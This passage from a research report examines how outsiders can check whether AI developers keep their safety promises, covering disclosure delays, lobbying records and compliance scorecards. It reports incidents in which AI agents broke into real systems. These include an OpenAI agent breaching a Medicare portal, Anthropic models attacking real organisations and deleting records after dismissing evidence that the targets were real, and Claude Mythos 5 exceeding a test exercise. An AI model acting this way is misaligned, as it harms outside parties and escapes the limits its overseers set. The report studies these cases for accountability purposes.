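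| Releasing a model that behaves in a certain way | Independent tests | Models open to the public | Claims about a model's safety | Tests differ from real use |

### Releases and archived policies

The date of a safety report is easy to find, but the date of the model's release can depend on what counts as a release. Google opened an "experimental" version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025, published a short safety report on 16 April and declared the model generally available on 17 June. The report therefore came 22 days after the release if the March date is used, or 62 days before it if the June date is used. A researcher has to choose one rule, such as the first day any member of the public could use the model, and apply it to every company.

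Web archives show what a policy said on the days when a program copied the page. If the copy from 3 May has the old wording and the copy from 17 May has the new one, the company changed it sometime in those two weeks. That is usually precise enough for research, but if a model came out on 10 May, the copies don't show whether the policy changed before or after the release.

Archives also help outsiders check small promises that nobody else is following. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it would release, within a week, a record of how one of its models had built a malicious software package. In its follow-up of 9 September, the company wrote, "We are releasing this transcript publicly". That could mean the record came out a month late, or that Anthropic was publishing it again with a fuller analysis. An archived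 copy of the company's website from 6 August would show whether the record was out by then.

### Lobbying, political spending and comments

Companies that lobby the US federal government file quarterly reports listing how much they spent, which issues they lobbied on and often which bills. Unlike the state records that He and colleagues used, these reports do not show which side a company took. A developer that says it welcomes regulation and lists California-style safety bills in its filings may have supported those bills or tried to weaken them.

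Political spending helps show which side of a policy debate a developer supports, because a committee that backs candidates usually has a known agenda. Committees registered with the Federal Election Commission must name their donors, but many political nonprofits don't have to. Executives also give their own money, so a researcher has to decide beforehand whether a founder's donation counts as the company's action.

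Comments on proposed rules are more useful than either, because each is a signed and dated position on a particular proposal. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information that ten US agencies had issued. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, mainly dropping very short ones, most of which came from individuals. The agencies had not posted 146 of the comments, so the researchers requested them under freedom of information law.

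Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. They did not compare what companies told regulators with what they told the public, but their collection would be a good place to start. However, it includes only proposals that led to some government response, so it leaves out any that companies quietly blocked.

### Staff and research

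Li's study of AI talk and hiring uses online résumés, and the same method could test whether a developer kept a promise to expand its safety work. Job ads are weaker evidence than résumés because a company can advertise a job and never fill it. Safety teams are also so small that a few departures can change the figures a lot. If five people leave a team of 25, it shrinks by a fifth, whether they left in protest or to start a company together.

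Some employees who leave AI developers publicly explain why, but the silence of others is weak evidence if they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign such agreements, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The number of departing employees who publicly criticised the company would probably have risen after that even if nothing else there had changed.

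Published research is easy to count, but the counts are unreliable evidence of what a company does. Companies choose which results to release and when, and one paper may represent a week's work or two years'. A researcher could use publications to test a promise to publish particular findings, but not a promise to take safety seriously.

### Access for outside testers

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic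 published its assessment on 23 October. This is the closest the field has to an outsider's record of a developer's model, and it exists only because Anthropic provided the model.

A developer can let an outside organization test one model and then withhold the next. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. At about the same time, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. A yes-or-no entry for "allows outside testing" would miss these details, so it is better to record the tester, dates and terms separately for each model.

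The terms can allow broad access. METR is allowed to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic has permitted its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

### Behaviour of released models

Anyone can test a model that is open to the public, so a developer cannot easily hide how it behaves. But a developer's models may behave quite differently. If an independent tester found that one of a company's models cheats on 8% of tasks and another on 60%, any single score for the company would depend almost entirely on which model the researcher picked.

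A model's behaviour is also hard to treat as its developer's deed, because the developer chose to release the model but may have tried hard to prevent behaviour such as cheating and failed. Behaviour is therefore good evidence about a factual claim, such as "this model rarely cheats", but weaker evidence about a promise to try to prevent cheating.

Tests also don't catch everything. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct as serious as what Mythos 5 later did on the open internet. When its researchers simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The researchers are cautious about those figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

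### Court files, inquiries and statutory reports

A lawsuit can reveal facts that no company would publish. California's allegation that OpenAI had more than 80 losses of control may turn out to be such a fact, but until a court tests it, it is one party's account, written to win a case. Later exhibits and sworn testimony are stronger evidence than the complaint, because the other side can question witnesses, and witnesses can be punished for lying.

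Legal files also cover an unrepresentative sample of conduct. Prosecutors bring cases they expect to win, and companies often settle before the documents become public. A developer with no lawsuits may have behaved well, or may be too small to be worth suing. Lawsuit counts therefore reflect how well known a developer is as well as how it behaved, so the files are best for checking particular dates and claims.

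Parliaments can also force the release of documents. In November 2026, after a senator's request, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website. Outsiders can use them to time the company's disclosure almost to the minute.

Legally required reports ought to be the best source, because the company does not choose whether to file. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but the public will see only anonymised summaries, which outsiders cannot use to compare companies. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise developers for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

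### Measuring the delay before disclosure

The time between an incident and its disclosure looks like a single number, but it contains several intervals, and each relates to a different promise:

- from the incident to its discovery by the company, which tests a promise to monitor models
- from discovery to the day the company tells the organisation affected, which tests a promise to warn victims promptly
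- from discovery to publication, which tests a promise of openness

The Australian case began when an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. The breach happened at about 4 or 5 am on Friday 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

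The public heard about the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced it at the United Nations in New York on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It found three the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. In August, Anthropic identified transcripts that it had missed in its first search. They contained a fourth case, from January, which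 it disclosed on 9 September.

| | OpenAI: Medicare | Anthropic: first three cases | Anthropic: fourth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | Earliest in April | January |
| Discovery | By 12 August | 24 July | August or early September |
| Notice to those affected | 10 September | 27 July | By 9 September |
| Publication | 23 September | 30 July | 9 September |
| **Incident to discovery** | 54 days at most | 85–114 days for the earliest | 182–251 days |
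| **Discovery to notice** | 29 days at least | 3 days | 39 days at most |
| **Discovery to publication** | 42 days at least | 6 days | 39 days at most |
| **Incident to publication** | 96 days | 91–120 days for the earliest | 221–251 days |

Some delays are ranges because Anthropic gives only the month for those events. For a case that happened in April, for example, the delay until 24 July is 85 to 114 days, depending on the day.

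Which company looks better depends on the interval measured. OpenAI took 96 days from incident to publication, which is within the range for Anthropic's earliest April case and less than half the delay for its January case. Anthropic took three days from discovery to notice for its first three cases, while OpenAI took at least 29. Because a researcher could favour either company by choosing the interval, it is better to fix it before collecting the dates.

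### Problems with the dates

Even simple dates need care, because time zones can shift them by a day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, a day earlier than the timeline above. The two dates can both be right, because 4 am on 19 June in eastern Australia was 11 am on 18 June in San Francisco. A one-day error matters little in this 96-day delay, though it would seriously distort a delay of three days.

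"Notice" can mean that a developer sent a message or that the affected organisation received it. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Anthropic had not managed to reach the third affected organisation when it published its July report, so its three-day figure describes when it sent the notices, not when everyone received them.

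The date of publication was not entirely OpenAI's choice either. Information Age reports that government staff worried that the company might announce the breach before they were ready. Some of the 13 days between the email and Albanese's speech therefore reflect the government's timetable, and it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the whole delay.

The date of discovery is the least reliable, because only the company knows it. The email of 10 September is in the government's files, but the August date shows only that OpenAI's own staff had documented the breach by 12 August. If they first saw it on 1 August, the delay before notice was 40 days, not 29. Anthropic's dates of discovery all come from Anthropic. A developer could make itself look prompt by dating discovery from the day its staff confirmed an incident rather than the day somebody first reported a problem.

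### Self-reports are statements too

Anthropic reported in July that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anyone who recorded those facts as deeds would have had to correct the number of incidents and the earliest date within six weeks. The September account adds that one of the models had deleted records while attacking a real company.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models behave in ways their developers don't intend. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the targets were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had said.

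Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting its errors, which it attributes partly to its wish to disclose quickly. If researchers measure only delay, a company that publishes a rough account after six days will score better than one that publishes an accurate account after six weeks, so the data should include later corrections alongside the dates.

Researchers also need a rule for what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven test runs, four of which involved attacks on the same target. OpenAI's apology refers to "Australian government websites", in the plural, so it could count as one incident or several. A single search found Anthropic's first three incidents, so they share dates of discovery and publication and are closer to one observation than to three in a statistical test of promptness.

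### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

A list of disclosure delays leaves out incidents that are still secret, so it makes companies look faster to disclose than they are. Suppose a developer has an incident at the start of each month for a year. It discloses those from odd-numbered months after one month and those from even-numbered months after ten. The true average delay is 5.5 months. But at the end of the year, the public knows about all six incidents from odd-numbered months and only one of the others, from February. The average delay for those seven is (6 × 1 + 10) / 7, or about 2.3 months.

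Outsiders sometimes find what a company has not published. On 4 September 2026 a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, with about 18,000 posts, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. A study of how quickly companies disclose incidents has no voluntary disclosure date for such a case. Researchers should still keep the case in the data, marked "found by others", because removing it would make the company's disclosure record look better than it is.

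After the wiki report, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for reporting such behaviour and would share it "in upcoming weeks". It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports on its models' behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also rolling out a new process for raising safety issues internally.

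OpenAI kept that promise in less than two weeks, which an outsider can confirm from the date on the page. The framework itself will take longer to test. The Medicare breach became public a week after the framework appeared, but OpenAI had known about the breach since August, so a fair test should use incidents the company discovers after 16 September.

### The 20% compute pledge

Some promises concern things that leave no public record. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. Compute means the specialised chips, and time on them, that developers need to train and study models.

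The pledge has at least two readings, and neither is "20% of OpenAI's compute", as people often shorten it. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year. Over the four years it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 unit-years in total.

| Reading | Compute for the team over four years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 300 unit-years | 20% |
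| 20% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 80 unit-years | 5.3% |
| 20% of one year's use of the 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 20 unit-years | 1.3% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 15. OpenAI published neither the total nor the team's share, so outsiders could not have checked any of the three.

The available evidence comes from insiders. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

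Leike complained under his own name, and the anonymous accounts agree with him. Together they are fairly strong evidence that the team did not get what it had been led to expect. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the exact promise, since nobody has published the allocation and the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI could also argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts. A careful coder would record the pledge as "reportedly broken, not verifiable" and note the sources for that judgment.

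### Internal use and the security of model weights

Outsiders also know very little about how developers use unreleased models. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI model without the safeguards of the company's public products, and one of the models in Anthropic's July report was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release. The public learned about both because they had attacked somebody. Internal models that cause no visible damage leave no public trace, and the risk summaries that California collects are confidential.

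The security of model weights is even harder to judge. Outsiders might learn of a theft, but a lack of reported thefts could mean either that a company has excellent security or that it has not noticed thefts. Publishing full details of the defences would help thieves. Independent auditors could inspect the defences in confidence, though audits like those that Illinois will require cover only what the law and the company's own framework demand.

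Promises that outsiders can't check should be recorded as missing data, not as broken promises. Wang and colleagues gave a zero where they found no documentation, which is reasonable for a score of public accountability but not for a test of whether developers keep their promises. Suppose a developer has made 20 promises, of which outsiders can check 14, and it has kept nine of those. Its true record is between 45%, if it broke all six of the others, and 75%, if it kept them all. Reporting this range is better than reporting only the 64% score for the promises outsiders can check, because that score is accurate for all 20 only if the developer kept the other six at the same rate.

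## How often have AI developers been found to do what they said?

The most detailed count so far found public evidence that AI companies had done about half of what they promised the White House. Other scorecards follow a single pledge, or grade companies' safety work without comparing it with what they said. Even for one simple promise, to publish a safety framework, estimates of the share of companies that kept it range from 38% to 71%, depending on which companies the researchers counted, when they looked and how strict they were.

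### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company passed 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24 (80%) and Google with 23 (77%). Apple came last with four (13%). However, it signed the commitments in July 2024, which gave it about five months to act, while the other companies had at least 15.

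Each indicator quotes the text of the pledges, which is often too vague to score, so the researchers wrote a test for each indicator. To pass on "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. The researchers read each company's main documents for evidence, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for more on every indicator.

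The scores are hardest to interpret for the pledge to protect model weights, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and a zero may mean only that a company published nothing. No company got full marks. But the researchers point out that for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to pass, so others could probably say more without weakening their defences.

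Elsewhere the researchers were generous, giving credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta received credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although its end-to-end encryption makes it impossible to detect the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Because credit for partial steps raises the overall figure of 53%, while companies' silence lowers it, the figure is not a reliable minimum.

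### Promises that do not apply to the company

The 16 companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. Eight of them don't make models that produce audio or images, and these eight passed all four indicators, in many cases because they had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged about 84%.

The eight companies without such models received 32 of the roughly 256 passes in the study. If all 32 were automatic, leaving them out lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. A single company's score can fall further, for example from 37% to 27% for a company that passed 11 indicators, four of them automatically.

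Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights fits them poorly. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero on this promise, and all five develop their own models. A company with no weights to protect therefore lost three points, even though a company with no images to mark gained four. Treating both cases as "not applicable" would be more consistent.

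The number of indicators also varies by commitment. Public reporting has seven, weight security has three, and rewards for finding vulnerabilities have two. A company can earn almost a quarter of the total score by publishing detailed documents about its models, more than twice what it can earn by protecting their weights from theft.

### How reliable the scores are

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. If each of them gave a pass about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the items by chance, because 0.53² + 0.47² = 0.502. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would then be:

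κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

Wang and colleagues describe their agreement as substantial, but a kappa of 0.51 counts as moderate on the most commonly used scale. They attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and to how much detail each company published. The whole team discussed the 117 disputed items and agreed on a score for each, so the final scores are probably better than one would expect from the kappa. Another team could still score many items differently. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores.

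The paper also contains inconsistent figures, which remain in the version published in conference proceedings. The abstract gives an overall average of 54% and a weight security average of 17%, but the results section gives 53.3% and 22.9%. For weight security, only the 17% fits the company scores. Three companies scored two-thirds, 11 scored zero and none got full marks, so even if the other two companies had also scored two-thirds, the average would be 20.8%.

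The individual scores in the text average 52.5%, probably because of a misprint. Adobe is listed with 36.7%, between companies with 50% and 43%. A score of 50% would make the average exactly 53.3%. None of these errors changes the main result, but the item scores that the researchers released are a safer starting point for anyone reusing the data.

An earlier and simpler check found a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. She found evidence of progress on testing models and marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. She relied on the companies' own short answers, so her check shares the main weakness of the larger study.

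### Four success rates for one pledge

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, and several groups have checked whether they did. The Midas Project (2025) assessed the first 16 signatories against a deadline of 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, the group announced that ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled the whole pledge, which leaves six (38%) that had.

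The Midas Project also gave the companies letter grades, ranging from a B− for Anthropic to an F for six companies. Unlike the count, the grades also reflect the quality of the policies. The group found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so a company could publish everything it had promised and still get a mediocre grade. Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and described them as one opinionated view.

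METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) allows a more lenient count. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the pledge, and 12 of the 20 had published a policy. METR's list includes Meta, which the Midas Project had put among the ten that fell short. Two of the 12, Magic and Nvidia, joined after the summit, so ten of the original 16 had published a policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a still higher rate. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those seven had published a framework. The other two, Mistral and Z.ai (the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu), had not published one almost 16 months after the deadline.

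| Source | Date | Companies counted | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | First 16 signatories | Every part of the pledge fulfilled in public | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| METR | December 2025 | All 20 signatories | A published policy | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| METR | December 2025 | First 16 signatories | A published policy | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | 7 leading developers that signed | A published framework | 5 of 7 (71%) |

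These figures are all reasonable, but they measure slightly different things. In the lenient counts, a company that published late still gets full credit. For example, the xAI framework that the Future of Life Institute cites is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline. The institute's count also leaves out smaller signatories, which may have less money and fewer staff to write one.

All four cover only the easy part of the pledge, and none tests the promise to hold back models that are too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's entry comes from its own answer to the institute's survey, so it is another statement by the company. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

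### What the AI Safety Index grades

The institute gave the evidence on each company to seven outside experts, who awarded grades in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. (One passage gives OpenAI a C+, but its score of 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ represents.)

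Only a few of the 37 indicators compare what a company said with what it did, although news reports often treat the scores as grades for keeping promises.

| Area | Indicators | What the experts graded | Compares words with deeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests that companies ran or allowed | No, conduct only |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, safeguards, incidents, military work | No, mainly conduct |
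| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published policies | No, words only |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans, research and internal monitoring | No, a mixture of both |
| Governance | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing policies and record | Partly |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosures, pledges, incident reports, lobbying | Partly |

A company could therefore get a poor grade for risk assessment without having promised any of the missing tests, or a good grade for its safety framework without following it. The institute's previous edition, in December 2025, described companies' practices as "far short of emerging global standards", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). This also compares companies with outside standards, which a company can fail to meet while keeping all its promises.

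Whistleblowing provides the clearest comparison of what companies said with what they did. Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies, and the institute obtained details of Meta's and Google DeepMind's arrangements from survey answers or related documents. The experts then looked at how companies had treated employees who spoke up, and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. In Meta's case, they cited its enforcement of an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company.

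This evidence is uneven because it comes mostly from disputes that reached the press. Some of the experts noted that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation. Those companies may treat critics well, or their critics may have stayed silent.

### Claims that rhetoric and conduct diverge

The institute goes further in its key findings and calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on reassuring messages from leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which it contrasts with those companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

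The case against OpenAI is the most specific. The experts cite its opposition to California's AI safety law (SB 53), its reversal within a month on legislation in Illinois, and its connection to the political fund Leading the Future. A researcher could compare these dated acts with the company's statements in favour of regulation.

The other two cases depend on who counts as the speaker. The experts contrast the public statements of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with how Google acts politically. But Hassabis runs only one part of Google, and other people may direct its lobbying. At xAI, the experts contrast Elon Musk's personal support for SB 1047, an earlier California bill, with the company's near silence on policy. Researchers coding these cases would record Hassabis and Google, or Musk and xAI, as separate speakers. Forecasters can learn from the mismatch that a leader's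 interviews are a poor guide to the company's lobbying, but it doesn't show that the company broke its word.

To support its general claim about commitments, the institute would need to list them, record which ones each company kept, and compare the result with a forecast that ignored them. It did not attempt this, so its conclusion may be right but rests on the experts' judgement.

### Small promises that outsiders can check

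The institute's evidence sheets contain better material for a test than its grades do. Several record modest promises that anyone can follow up:

- **Anthropic's system prompts.** A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives its chatbot. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes. The log exists, but the programmer Simon Willison noticed in 2025 that the published text omitted the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. The institute found that this was still true in 2026.
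- **xAI's system prompts.** In 2025, after unauthorised changes to its prompts had twice caused embarrassing behaviour by its chatbot Grok, xAI published them and promised to update them regularly. By June 2026 the latest update was from December 2025. "Regularly" has no fixed meaning, and xAI may not have changed its prompts in the meantime, so a coder could not safely call this promise broken.
- **Meta's model specification.** Meta's latest framework promises a document describing how it intends its models to behave. Meta had not published one by June 2026, but it had set no deadline.
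- **Sharing threats with rivals.** Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about dangerous flaws and threats. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so. It did not say which companies had shared anything, or what.

Anthropic kept most of its promise, xAI's and Meta's promises remain unresolved, and only the companies that made the fourth know how well they kept it. A yes-or-no score would hide these differences, as well as how little of the uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence. Two of the four promises are hard to judge because the companies did not say when they would act.

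### Who gave the grades, and what they could not know

The experts did not use fixed weights for the indicators, and each graded only the areas within their expertise. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely they agreed. The scale is too rough for Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, 0.88 to 0.87, to be meaningful.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share that concern. This could lead the experts to judge every company more harshly without changing the ranking. It could also make them especially harsh on companies that dismiss such risks, as they say Mistral does.

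Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. The company publishes its models' weights, so customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that "open, independently scrutinized models" guard against a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection is partly valid where the institute grades protections that a developer can maintain only by keeping control of its model, such as preventing customers from training the safeguards away. It does not apply where the institute checks whether Mistral published the framework it had promised in Seoul, because a company that releases open weights can still publish a document. Meta published its framework while it was also releasing open models. Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, where it could have described safety work that outsiders cannot see.

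Survey answers can affect the grades. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded and took the top five places. Companies with more safety work to describe may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit. xAI answered for earlier editions but not this one, and its grade fell from a D to an F. The index cannot show how much of that fall reflects a change in xAI's conduct.

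The experts also could not take account of undisclosed incidents. They gave Anthropic the highest grade for current harms, a B−, which was a fair summary of the public record, but that record lacked some of the most relevant facts. By 3 June, Anthropic's models had already broken into real organisations' systems during tests in January and April, but the company did not discover this until the summer.

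### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 indicators to measure how much 13 companies disclose about their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95.

The fall may reflect changes to the index rather than less disclosure by the same companies. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators and added new ones, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. To test whether companies had become more secretive, a researcher would have to apply one year's indicators to both years' documents for the companies in both editions.

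Who wrote each company's report may also affect the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. A company that writes its own report knows where its documents are and can disclose new information to earn a point.

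This index measures only what companies do. A company earns credit for disclosing how much computing power it used, whether or not it promised to. A company can therefore score well without keeping its promises. IBM, which scored highest, was among the first companies to sign the Seoul commitments, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to publish a safety policy, but IBM was not among the 12 companies that METR found had done so by December 2025.

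The transparency index also does not independently confirm the White House study, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both and the study took its method from an earlier edition of the index. If that method gives higher scores to companies that are good at producing documents, it will do so in both. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scores.

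Scorecards of this kind may become harder to compile. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A company could fully keep its promise by reporting to a government in confidence and still score zero on a scorecard based on public documents.

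### Why a list of broken promises gives no rate

Campaigners and journalists also collect cases in which AI companies contradicted themselves. The campaign group ControlAI has published one such collection, *Artificial Guarantees*. Even if every entry is accurate, readers can't work out from these lists how often companies keep their word, because the lists leave out kept promises.

A list of broken promises can be misleading if it leaves out how many promises each developer made. If one developer breaks ten of its 200 promises and another breaks six of its 12, the first looks worse on the list, even though it broke 5% of its promises and the second broke half. A developer that promises nothing would look perfect because it has no promises to break.

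Uneven attention also biases lists of broken promises. Journalists and campaigners look harder at famous companies, and they are more likely to notice a broken promise about human extinction than one about updating a web page. If a researcher trained a model on such a list, its predictions would reflect which promises attract attention as well as which ones fail.

The lists are still useful for finding statements and checking dates. A researcher could go back to the document that contained each listed promise and code every other promise in it, which would add kept promises to the sample. Each document would still have been selected because it contained a broken promise, so the researcher should also add documents chosen at random.

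### Which promises companies keep

The rate depends much more on the type of promise than the overall averages suggest. For some of the indicators, the table shows how many of the 16 White House signatories passed each one.

| Promise | Companies that passed |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
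| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Test for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies do best on promises they can keep by publishing a document or joining a group. For example, most Seoul signatories eventually published a framework. All 16 White House signatories met the criterion for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven met the criterion for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks.

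Some of the successes would probably have happened without any pledge. A company that sells a model has good reason to describe what the model can do, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on the indicator for such descriptions to market forces. Because every company passed, a forecaster also can't use this indicator to tell one company from another.

The low scores are harder to interpret, because a company can score low either by breaking a promise or by keeping it without public evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government because they had signed public agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Another company might have briefed officials privately and got no credit.

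A company that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws has every reason to advertise the scheme, because it works only if people have heard of it. The lack of any public mention is therefore fairly good evidence that a company did not do what it said. In the White House study, the average score on this commitment was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This is the study's strongest evidence of companies failing to do what they said, although the score for weight security is lower.

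Nobody has yet produced a comparable rate for costly conditional promises, such as a promise to hold back a dangerous model. Outsiders seldom know whether the condition has been met, and several leading developers have weakened these promises before anyone could test them. The existing rates therefore mostly cover cheap, visible acts and may be a poor guide to what a company would do if keeping a promise meant losing a lot of money.

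### Why a compliance score is not yet a prediction

A compliance score describes what a company had done by a certain date. To test whether it predicts anything, researchers would have to compare it with what the company did afterwards. Four developers appear in both the White House study, which uses evidence to the end of 2024, and the 2026 safety index. Of these, OpenAI scored highest in the White House study, followed by Anthropic, Google and Meta. The order was the same in the index, except that Anthropic came ahead of OpenAI. This similarity is encouraging, but four companies are too few to rule out luck. Both studies also give companies credit for publishing a lot about safety, so the similar rankings may reflect a lasting habit of disclosure.

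Most of the scorecards also lack a comparison group. The White House study and the Midas Project's tracker cover only companies that signed the commitments, so they cannot show whether signatories behaved differently from other companies. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard covers nine developers, including two that did not sign the Seoul commitments, which allows a very small comparison.

| | Published a framework by June 2026 | Had not published one |
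|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Mistral, Z.ai |
| Did not sign | None | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |

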